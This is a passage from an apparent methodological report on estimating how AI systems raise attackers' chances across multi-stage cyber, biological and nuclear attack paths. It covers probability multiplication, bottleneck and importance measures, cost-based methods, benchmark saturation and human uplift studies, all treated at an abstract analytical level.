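Outside help gives an attacker another way to complete a stage. An attacker who has a 0.1 chance of succeeding alone, and who can otherwise turn to a helper with a 0.2 chance, has a 0.28 chance overall if the two are independent. But a capable helper may assist with several stages, so success at those stages would not be independent. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the helper refuses or goes to the police. If participants in an evaluation may not consult anyone, the evaluation measures an isolated attacker, and the scenario should describe one too.

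### Do long lists make any risk look tiny?

Multiplying a one-half chance across twenty steps gives a total probability of about one in a million. An analyst could make the total even smaller by splitting the steps further and still assigning one half to each. Many estimates can fairly be criticized on these grounds, because one half feels like a generous guess for any single step when there are no data.

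The error comes from the guessed probabilities, however, not from the number of stages. At 95% per step, the chance of completing twenty steps is 36%. When an analyst splits a stage, each part needs a higher probability than the original stage so that the product stays the same. For example, a stage with a 50% chance splits into two equal parts with a 71% chance each.

The corporate network test shows that high success probabilities per step can be realistic. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step intrusion in two of ten attempts, equivalent to about 95% success at each step. Even a true completion rate of 3%, at the bottom of the statistical interval, would imply about 90% per step. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the intrusion in six of ten attempts, equivalent to about 98% per step. An estimate of 50% for each step would have put the chance of completing all 32 at less than one in four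 billion.

Long lists also magnify the error from ignoring dependence. If the mixed group from the earlier example faced twenty stages instead of three, about one person in 870 would complete them all. Multiplying the average scores would give about one in 2.5 quadrillion.

### Mueller and Bunn on nuclear terrorism

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, calculated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world over ten years, using one set of inputs he considered plausible. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, considered the series of barriers terrorists would have to overcome and judged the likelihood vanishingly small. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report Mueller's estimate as one in three billion a year. Bunn's estimate works out to just over 3% a year, about a hundred million times higher.

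Bunn's model has a short sequence of stages with alternatives at the start. A terrorist group first chooses one of four ways of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. Bunn weights each way's chance of success by the chance that the group chooses it, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the chances of completing two further stages. This gives a 5.6% chance of success per attempt. Bunn assumes an average of 0.6 attempts a year and uses the retry formula to convert this figure into a chance per year and per decade. Mueller, by contrast, multiplies the chances of success along a single sequence of steps.

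GovAI cites the two as an example of experts who reach vastly different conclusions with similar models. Both models multiply probabilities, but the number of steps each analyst divides the path into may explain much of the gap. If every step has a one-in-three chance, three steps give 3.7%, close to Bunn's figure for one attempt, and twenty steps give one in 3.5 billion, close to Mueller's total. To get Bunn's 5.6% from twenty steps, each would need a chance of about 87%. An analyst who moved from three steps to twenty without raising the probability of each would reduce the estimated risk to almost zero without any new evidence about terrorists.

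Bunn's total is also sensitive to its inputs. Halving the probabilities of obtaining the material and of turning it into a weapon lowers the ten-year probability from 29% to 8%. A probability per attempt is also easy to confuse with a probability per year. In an example of a counterterrorism policy, Bunn applies the policy's effect to the yearly probability instead of the probability per attempt and gets 9.4% over ten years, but his stated assumptions give about 15%.

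Nobody can check either total, because no such attack has happened and few attempts are known. Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning one with too little data for any probability to be meaningful. They would use the models to find out where analysts disagree, and Bunn presented his model partly as a way to make assumptions explicit. Evaluators could reasonably use staged models of AI risk in the same ways, and unlike Bunn and Mueller, they can test people and AI systems on some of the stages.

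### Attackers who choose their route

Both gate formulas treat the probabilities as fixed, but attackers can change their plans in response to what they see. This was the main issue in a dispute over a computer-based assessment of bioterrorism risk that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced in 2006. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published a highly critical review of the assessment, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

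The DHS model was an event tree with 17 stages. Some branches represented terrorists' decisions and others defenders' actions, and experts supplied probabilities for all of them. According to the National Research Council, a typical path through the tree might have a probability of around one in ten billion. That figure is so small mostly because the tree has so many paths, and the probabilities of all of them, including those that end in failure, must add up to one.

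The council called it "a fundamental problem" to represent terrorists' decisions only as random events. Terrorists, unlike storms, can observe defences and adapt. The council argued that the analysis should produce the probability of a terrorist's choice, and that DHS had instead asked experts to supply it at the start. As a result, the chance of terrorists choosing a weapon would stay the same in the DHS model even if scientists discovered that the weapon was far more or less harmful than they had thought.

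The National Research Council wanted DHS to explore other models "in addition to using event trees". It proposed decision trees in which the attacker takes whichever branch promises the most damage, and models in which defenders invest first and attackers respond. It also recommended red teaming, and advised against basing any decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

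Some of the alleged faults were mathematical. In one example, a group that has carried out a successful attack has a 90% chance of getting away with each further one. The expected number of attacks is then 10, but the original DHS formula gave 1.25 and a revised version gave 91. The council added that even a correct formula would be doubtful, because one attack would change the defences and therefore every probability in the tree. The same objection applies to any retry formula that keeps p fixed while the defenders are learning.

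In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said the reviewers had found only one real mathematical mistake in its work, which had not affected the results. In response to the main criticism, it said its experts had already considered terrorists' intelligence and objectives when they gave their probabilities. It also argued that the council's alternatives amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. DHS said even the US government could not always predict this, so a realistic model would need to use what terrorists believe about the consequences. It added that a simpler analysis, done in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities.

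Ezell, Bennett and colleagues also defended the method in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows and that terrorism is no different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. They were not neutral, since Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Ezell had polled experts for the department's reply.

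Their argument shows that an expert can put a probability on a terrorist's choice, but not that the probability will stay accurate when conditions change. Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take more hostages and attempt more assassinations, with a similar loss of life.

Evaluators face the same difficulty when they compare a path with and without an AI system. Suppose attackers can take route X, which succeeds 5% of the time, or route Y, which succeeds 2% of the time, and nine in ten choose X. Their average success rate is 4.7%. An AI system then raises route Y's success rate to 10%. If the evaluator assumes attackers choose as before, the average rises only to 5.5%, but if they all switch to Y, it rises to 10%. DHS was right that attackers may not know which route is best, so the lower figure could be closer to the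 truth. But an AI system might also help them compare the routes, a possibility the evaluator rules out by keeping the old choices.

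## Calculating which stage is the bottleneck

Most evaluation teams can't test every stage thoroughly, so they need to know which one is the bottleneck. Analysts use the word in at least four ways. It can mean the stage with the lowest conditional success probability, the stage where an improvement could most raise the chance of completing the path, the stage that takes the most money or time, or the stage that AI is most likely to change. These can be four different stages. The cook with the wedding cake may spend the most time baking, fail most often on the drive, and get the most help from an AI system with the schedule.

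The second meaning is the most useful for judging risk because it refers to the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The others are often easier to estimate, but relying on them can lead evaluators to test the wrong stage.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker must complete stages A, B and C, with conditional success probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.02. The chance of completing all three is 0.009. An AI system that made success at A certain would double this to 0.018. A system that raised the probability of success at C to 0.2 would increase the overall chance tenfold, to 0.09, even though four in five attackers who reached C would still fail there.

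Because the probabilities multiply, improving a stage with success probability p can raise the overall probability by a factor of at most 1/p. The limit is 2 for stage A, about 1.1 for stage B and 50 for stage C. Stage C is therefore the bottleneck in both senses, with the lowest probability and the largest possible gain. The same stage always meets both definitions if the path has no alternative routes and changing one stage's probability doesn't affect the others.

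If C rises to 0.9, the chance of completing the path becomes 0.405. Making A certain would raise it to 0.81, whereas making B or C certain would raise it only to 0.45, so A is now the bottleneck. Evaluators who had built all their tests around C would be measuring a stage where further improvement adds little to the chance of completing the path.

A rough estimate is often enough to find the bottleneck. In the original example, stage C remains the bottleneck until its probability passes 0.5, so experts could underestimate it by a factor of 20 and still choose the right stage. But their estimate of the whole path's probability would also be too low by a factor of 20.

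### Does help at an easy stage matter?

Anterola and colleagues argue that if the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed, even very large AI assistance at the stages that mostly require information may not substantially raise an attacker's overall chance of success. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the increase.

Making success at stage A certain adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of completing the path when C is at 0.02, but 40.5 points when C is at 0.9. In absolute terms, the argument holds as long as C stays very low. In relative terms, making A certain doubles the chance in both cases, because C cancels out of the ratio. The relative effect is small only if the stage's probability was already close to 1, as with B, where help can raise the total by at most about 11%.

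Relative changes in the chance of success matter when the harm would be very large. With one attempt a year, raising the chance of success from 0.009 to 0.018 doubles the expected harm and shortens the average wait for a success from 111 years to 56.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies the same reasoning to defence. It treats the risk of extinction as the product of the probabilities that a catastrophe happens, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves the total, so the paper advises comparing how many times each could be halved. A defender can keep halving a probability, but an attacker cannot raise one above 1, so an attacker with a 0.5 chance at stage A can double it only once.

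A benchmark score near the maximum shows that an AI system can do the benchmark's tasks, but not that attackers could already do them without it. Anterola and colleagues sketch a biological threshold that would apply if AI multiplied the overall chance of success by, for example, two. They add that the improvement must come mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery, because gains at stages where AI already scores highly would leave the overall chance unchanged. That reasoning holds only if attackers could already complete those stages without AI. In the earlier comparison of novices and expert teams, help at the first stage alone more than tripled the novice's overall chance, and the requirement about where the improvement comes from would exclude that increase.

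Help with an early stage also makes help with a later stage more valuable. Raising C from 0.02 to 0.2 adds 8.1 percentage points if A is 0.5, and 16.2 points if an earlier AI system has already raised A to 1. Anterola and colleagues accept that their reassurance is temporary and depends on the later stages staying hard.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers have several standard ways to calculate how much each part of a system matters. Karanta's *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology* (2011) distinguishes importance measures, which show how much a part contributes to the overall risk, from sensitivity measures, which show how much the risk changes after a small change in that part. In practice the two overlap. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, define the most common measures for machines whose components may fail. The same formulas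 work for an attack if its stages replace the components.

*Birnbaum's measure*, from 1969, is the rate at which the overall chance changes as one stage's probability changes. It equals the overall chance if the stage were certain minus the overall chance if it were impossible. In a path without alternatives, this is the product of the other stages' probabilities, so the stage's own probability does not affect it.

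The *improvement potential* is the gain from making the stage certain to succeed. It equals Birnbaum's measure multiplied by 1 − p. No component is perfect, so engineers also use the *credible improvement potential*, the gain from raising the stage's probability of success to a realistically achievable level. For the table, suppose an AI system could raise both A and B to 0.95 but C only to 0.03.

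| Measure | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability without AI | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Birnbaum's measure | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Improvement potential | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.441 |
| Credible improvement potential | 0.0081 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| Largest possible factor (1/p) | 2 | 1.1 | 50 |

C is the bottleneck on every measure except the credible improvement potential, where A matters most because this AI system helps much more with A. Evaluators should calculate the improvement potential to find the stage where a future breakthrough would be most dangerous, and the credible improvement potential to find the stage where the present system adds most to the risk.

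In reactor safety, the factor in the last row is called *risk achievement worth*. A team at the American research organization Battelle that included Davis, Denning and Saltos defined it for the US nuclear regulator, along with *risk reduction worth*. A safety feature's risk achievement worth shows how important the feature is for keeping the risk at its present level, and its risk reduction worth shows how much improving the feature could reduce the risk. If the accident is a completed attack, a stage's risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if attackers always completed that stage, or 1/p. Risk reduction worth doesn't help rank required stages, because completely blocking any one of them would reduce the risk to zero. A defender has to compare how hard each would be to block.

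These measures can also show where better data would be most useful. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, ranking the components, and then spending most of the effort on getting good data for the important ones. In the example, if A is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of completing the path is between 0.7% and 1.1%. If C is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.08, the chance is between 0.2% and 3.6%. A study that narrowed the range for C would therefore be far more useful than another test of A.

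In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the US nuclear regulator that the definition of importance is "somewhat arbitrary" and that an incomplete risk model distorts the rankings. The committee preferred to calculate directly how a decision would change the risk of an accident, and to use importance measures where that was difficult. An evaluator with an estimate for every stage can follow this advice by calculating the risk for the whole path with and without the AI system.

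### When the bottleneck depends on the attacker

Rausand cautions that Birnbaum's derivative requires independent components, which attack stages rarely are.

In the earlier mixed group, a skilled tenth had a 0.8 chance at every stage and the rest had 0.1. Making any one of the three stages certain for everyone raises the share who complete the path from 5.2% to 7.3%, a factor of 1.4. Yet stage A looks like the bottleneck because its 17% success rate is the lowest of the three, and the 1/p rule suggests that making it certain could raise the total nearly sixfold. A's rate is lowest only because A comes first, since the stages are equally hard for each person.

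Calculating the bottleneck separately for each type of attacker avoids this error. It also shows that removing the difficulty of one stage raises weaker attackers' chances by a larger factor. In the same example, if AI made one stage certain to succeed, a skilled person's chance would rise from 51% to 64%, while an unskilled person's would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If there were 100 unskilled attackers for every skilled one, unskilled attackers would go from completing a minority of the attacks to completing most of them.

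Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models biological risk as a chain of steps and assumes that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones. In this model, a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator when there are many steps, but weaker actors quickly become the most likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who can succeed.

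### When there is another way round

When an attacker has alternatives, the lowest probability is a poor guide to the bottleneck. In the earlier OR-gate example, alternatives with chances of 0.1 and 0.2 gave a combined chance of 0.28. Adding 0.1 to the better one raises this to 0.37, while adding it to the worse one gives 0.36. Rausand states the general rule that, on Birnbaum's measure, the weakest component matters most when all are necessary and the strongest matters most when any one is enough.

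Blocking one route may also move the attacker to another. In the earlier path with a 0.9% chance of success, suppose stage C has a second route with a 0.016 chance of success, slightly worse than the usual route's 0.02. An attacker with time for only one route chooses the usual one. If defenders block it, a model that omits the second route predicts that the attack is impossible, but the attacker switches routes and the chance of completing the path falls only to 0.72%. Blocking only the second route has no effect because the attacker wasn't using it, but blocking both stops the attack. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the same problem in power stations, where a group of components may be significant for risk even though none is significant individually.

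Attackers may also switch routes because an AI system has improved the second one, as with routes X and Y earlier. A test of the usual route would then show no uplift. Evaluators should therefore look for other ways attackers could get the same result before treating a bottleneck as reassuring.

Anterola and colleagues' biological model treats acquisition and delivery as stages with several possible routes. They warn that giving either stage a single low probability understates the attacker's chance of success. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about whether the routes are interchangeable, and that the answer may depend on the type of attacker.

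The *Fussell-Vesely measure* does take account of routes. Applied to attacks, it is the share of completed attacks that include a given stage or route. It is 100% for any stage that every attacker must complete, so it is informative only when attackers have alternatives.

### Google DeepMind's cost-based method

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) identify bottlenecks by cost. They argue that the main danger of AI in cybersecurity is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, begins with a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation.

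They chose seven attack types for the basket, drawing on databases of past incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They selected types that were common, could do serious damage, and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They plan to keep updating the basket because they expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the resources each stage requires.

The team drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from incident records, then checked it with ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts considered 13 attacks with exceptionally high impact, all from 2010 or later. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and the money each phase would require. They gave ranges instead of single figures, rated their own confidence, and estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need. To make the answers comparable, they all assumed the same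 attacker, a Google cyber expert of median skill working without AI.

Seven of the attacks had two reviewers, who could revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasoning. The other six had one reviewer each, and a second expert commented anonymously. The team then converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and added the other expenses. It defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

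This cut-off is generous. The team divided attacks into seven phases, so if every phase cost the same, each would take 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. Across the 13 attacks, phases passed the cut-off 34 times, or between two and three per attack. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack, because a phase that takes 18% of the cost stops being a bottleneck if the analyst splits it into two equal phases. Reactor engineers have had similar trouble with cut-offs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that different applications used different numerical limits for "high" importance, and that nobody knew how those limits related to the risk of an accident.

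More importantly, a stage can take little time or money and still stop most attackers. Suppose that A takes 60 days in the earlier example, B takes 35 and C takes 5. C would not count as a bottleneck because it takes only 5% of the time, even though 98% of the attackers who reach it fail. If attackers could repeat C until it worked, they would need 50 tries on average, or 250 days, and C would take up most of the total time. Estimates of time or money therefore reflect a low chance of success only if they include the failed tries. Experts who estimate what it would take to repeat a known success may leave some of those out, and choosing only high-impact attacks excludes attempts that failed early.

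Murray and colleagues put more emphasis on the likelihood of each step. They argue that likelihood can also be used to identify bottlenecks and may suit more types of risk than cost does. Likelihood is probably better for judging whether an attack would succeed, while cost is still useful for estimating how often attackers could afford to try.

### What does not transfer to physical harm

The bottleneck can differ even between two kinds of cyberattack. Anterola and colleagues used stage probabilities from a ransomware study in which AI was expected to help most with getting into a network and running code there. In the simulated corporate network they wanted to model, AI agents struggled most with later stages. Varying the probabilities of two of those later stages changed the estimated chance of success from about 5% to about 12%.

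For biological attacks, there is nothing comparable to the 12,000 records or the 13 detailed cases. Anterola and colleagues call this a difference in kind. Analysts of cyberattacks can correct a poor estimate using breach reports and test results. Experts can estimate the probability of each stage of a sophisticated biological attack, but they cannot check those estimates against real attacks because nobody has observed how often modern attackers complete each stage.

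The survey would also be harder to repeat. Security experts know roughly how long a break-in takes because they can legally break into systems they have permission to test, but few people have comparable experience of the later stages of a mass-casualty attack. Converting each obstacle into a salary cost also assumes that an attacker can overcome it with enough paid work, which is doubtful for a licence, a guarded material or a skill that only a few people have.

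Parts of the procedure would still be useful. Evaluators could ask experts for ranges, specify one attacker for all of them to imagine, and have a second expert review each estimate. They could also ask for both costs and conditional success probabilities, and report whether the two give the same bottleneck.

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But this limit applies only to the product of the number of attempts and the chance of success. The record would look much the same if almost nobody tried, if most attackers failed at the first stage, or if all attackers reached the last stage and failed there.

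## Testing one stage at a time

The record of past attacks doesn't show where attackers fail, so evaluators have to produce their own evidence. Much of it comes from isolated stage tests, in which the evaluator supplies the output of the earlier stages and tests a single stage. These tests are fairly cheap and easy to repeat.

### What each kind of test holds fixed

The four main kinds of isolated stage test differ in how much the evaluator settles in advance.

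| Kind of test | What the evaluator fixes | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The problem, its wording, the data and the right answer | How often the system gives that answer |
| Graded long answer | The problem and the marking scheme | How correct and complete a written answer is |
| Agent task | The starting files, software, time limit and definition of success | Whether the system can produce a working result on a computer |
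| Comparison of people | The task, the time and the resources apart from AI | How much access to AI changes people's results |

Question sets specify the most in advance, including that there is a problem and what it is. In a laboratory, noticing that something has gone wrong can be much of the work. OpenAI has begun to use some questions whose answers cannot have been in any model's training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model must estimate how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis.

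With a long answer, the test-taker must also decide what to include. Marking takes longer, and two markers may disagree. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI grader built to speed up marking, but concludes that its accuracy needs more rigorous study. One of the difficulties was writing a marking scheme that dealt properly with the order of steps.

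Agent tasks let the system run software, look at the result and correct its mistakes. Each of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* matches a step on one path. All eight AI models in the study did better than the median human expert on all three tasks. But the tasks do not cover every step, and the models' results on some steps are weak evidence of how they would do on the others.

Only the comparison of people measures uplift directly. The other three kinds of test measure the AI system itself, often alongside a score from human experts. Comparing the two scores shows whether the system knows more than the experts, but not how much of its knowledge a novice could use.

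### Scores far above the experts'

The biosecurity organization SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the best-known question set in this field. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. They are meant to test know-how that people would struggle to find online, and they exclude openly hazardous material.

Each question on the test has several statements, typically four to ten, and test-takers score only if they select all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

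AI models passed that mark in 2025, and their scores have kept rising. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship model, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, which suggests that such shortcuts do not explain its lead over the experts.

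Small differences between these scores mean very little. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it updated the software it uses to run the VCT. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%, so their ranking reversed even though the models were the same. Anthropic does not consider the deviations meaningful.

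Equal scores can also come from different tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the AI model Beam 52%, the same score as GPT-5.5, but Beam answered only the 107 questions that need no images. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that companies used different variants of the VCT and their reports often left out details a reader would need. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable reporting criteria for any one evaluation.

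Refusals also make models' scores harder to compare. SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out of the score, which is sensible when the aim is to measure what a model knows, but models refuse different questions. On a sister test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered.

The VCT results indicate that expert-level written advice on practical virology problems is no longer scarce, so a threat model that relies on its scarcity is out of date. It is much less certain how this affects a novice's chance of completing a stage. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considered the VCT substantially more informative than the other two most common question sets because it aims at practical know-how. They were still sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice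 questions.

### Questions that no longer tell models apart

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Ho and Berg found that, of the three most common question sets, all but the VCT were largely saturated by June 2025.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues examined results on individual tasks, not just total scores, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (RAND, August 2026). They found that many tasks no longer showed what new models can do that older ones could not. A group of harder tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers had theoretical reasons to consider relevant to real-world risk.

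Their method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. An analyst estimates all three quantities from a table of which models answered which questions. The information that a question gives about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance. If two questions have the same discrimination, one that a model gets right half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it gets right 99% of the time.

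Most questions in a benchmark may contribute almost nothing on this measure. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the formula to the answers of 29 models and found that a small number of questions supplied most of the information in the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) therefore considers adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each question based on how the model did on the previous ones, as in some school and university entrance exams.

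Saturation can hide a change in risk. Suppose every recent model correctly answers the same 80 questions on a 100-question benchmark. An older model gets 5 of the other 20 right and a newer one gets 15. The newer model correctly answers three times as many of the questions that still separate models, but the total score rises only from 85% to 95%. If those 20 questions test the bottleneck stage, that small rise may be the most important result in the report.

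A question that doesn't separate models may still be informative about risk. If every model can answer it, including models that anyone can download, attackers can get that piece of help from many places and no single company can withhold it. An evaluator should record that result and stop asking the question. Evaluators should keep asking questions that every model fails, because the first correct answers could be an early warning. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more information from the easy questions by examining how models reached their correct answers and using that to predict how they will do on harder ones.

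### What happens when people use the AI

OpenAI drew its five-stage list from a study it published in January 2024, which it then believed to be the largest of its kind. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, one per stage, in random order.

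Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. Participants with the model were no faster, taking roughly 20 to 30 minutes per task.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could have detected only very large effects. If OpenAI had compared only total accuracy, without the adjustment, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI noted that the usual tests are designed mainly to limit false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be the worse mistake here.

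The gap between biologists and students is hard to interpret because they used different versions of the model. The biologists had a research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time dealing with its refusals. The figures therefore don't prove that experts gain more from AI than novices, because the gap could come from the difference in access.

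OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate what the results could support, and made the same criticism of a RAND study from the same month, which tested only whether people could produce a plan. The objection is fair for both studies because, as OpenAI acknowledged, a written answer about a physical stage is evidence only of knowledge about that stage.

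The 2024 figures are out of date. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did coding and agent tasks, each in only one of the two conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks.

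Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The study's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate uses an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three benchmarks with an expert baseline.

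The contrast with 2024 can't all be attributed to better models, because Zhang and colleagues' participants also had far more time, could check one model against another, and faced different tasks. The written part also rests on only ten people, however many questions each answered, and some participants had tested AI models before.

The AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, which is perhaps the study's most useful result for threat modelling. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. An evaluator who entered the models' own score for novices in a risk model would have used nearly double the correct figure. Novices' scores could also rise if people learn to use the models better.

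Participants were also overconfident. Those with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake on a question set loses one mark, but someone working through a sequence of stages would carry it into the next stage.

### What a supplied input removes

Zhang and colleagues found no uplift on one of their eight benchmarks, a long virology task in which participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%. They think this is because both groups received the key scientific paper. Finding that paper would have been a large part of the work, and perhaps the part where AI helped most, which left only reading and interpretation. The models did not have the paper, and this result is weaker than the others because of a mistake in the participants' instructions and some refusals. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to every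 test of an isolated stage, because an evaluator who supplies an input removes the difficulty of getting it.

Supplying too little can also distort a test. Ho and Berg discuss a question set that asks models to spot errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct version, so a model that excels at this task may be solving a problem few people have.

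The success rate at a stage also depends on the quality of the input from the previous one. Suppose attackers complete stage C 80% of the time if they did stage B well, and 20% of the time if they barely completed it. An evaluator who tests C alone will probably supply a well-made input and report 80%. But if only a quarter of the AI-assisted novices who reach C did B well, their actual success rate at C is 35%.

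The clearest historical case is the Nth Country Experiment. In May 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began paying physicists to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public sources. The three participants had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They had basic computing and technical support but could use only unclassified information. The experiment ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

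This was a very good test of a single stage in isolation. The participants matched a specific kind of actor, they worked for years instead of hours, and people who knew real designs judged the result. It showed that secrecy about design was a weaker barrier than a government might have hoped, at least against trained physicists.

But the three physicists didn't have to obtain fissile material, which is the main barrier, or build and deliver a weapon. A government that treated their success as the chance of a new country getting the bomb would have greatly overestimated that chance. If trained physicists can nearly always complete the design stage, then by the 1/p rule even perfect help with design would hardly raise their chance of completing the whole path. We also can't infer from one team of physicists how a group without that training would do.

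### Where the tests bunch

Evaluators write more tests for stages that are easier to test. The result is *coverage bias*, in which the amount of evidence about a stage depends on how easy it is to test rather than how much it affects the path to harm. Written knowledge is easier to test than manual work, access to equipment or dealings with suppliers, because an expert can write the questions and a computer can mark the answers.

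Most published evaluations are of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum listed 18 public sources on biological safety evaluations from 2023 and 2024, without claiming to be exhaustive; twelve used benchmarks and six used controlled studies. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found that the companies' tests generally did not measure manual skill and only marginally addressed access to laboratories and equipment, the two obstacles that sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons stress most.

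But they only partly accepted the sceptics' case. Some tacit knowledge can be put into words, so high scores on questions about it should still influence someone who considers it an important barrier. Many people also already have access to laboratories.

Even within one stage, tests can cover some kinds of work better than others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. It argues that existing benchmarks, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Scientists rarely publish their failed experiments or blurred pictures, so a test made from published figures contains mostly easy cases. The system card that Turner describes also includes a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms,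 which is closer to practical work but still doesn't involve anyone doing the physical tasks.

A test can also fail to measure its stage because of how it is scored. Anthropic plans to drop an automated design test from future system cards because it increasingly doubts that high scores mean the designs would work biologically. The scoring could reject some valid approaches and accept some that would fail. Dropping such a test leaves a gap in the evaluation, but that is better than reporting an untrustworthy score.

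Coverage bias distorts results most when an evaluator averages across stages. With 80 questions on stage A, 15 on B and 5 on C, a model that scores 95% on A, 60% on B and 0% on C gets 85% overall. A later model that also answers three of the five questions on C correctly gets 88%, a change that most readers would ignore. Reporting each stage separately avoids this and requires no extra testing. It also shows which stages have no score.

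### What an isolated test can establish

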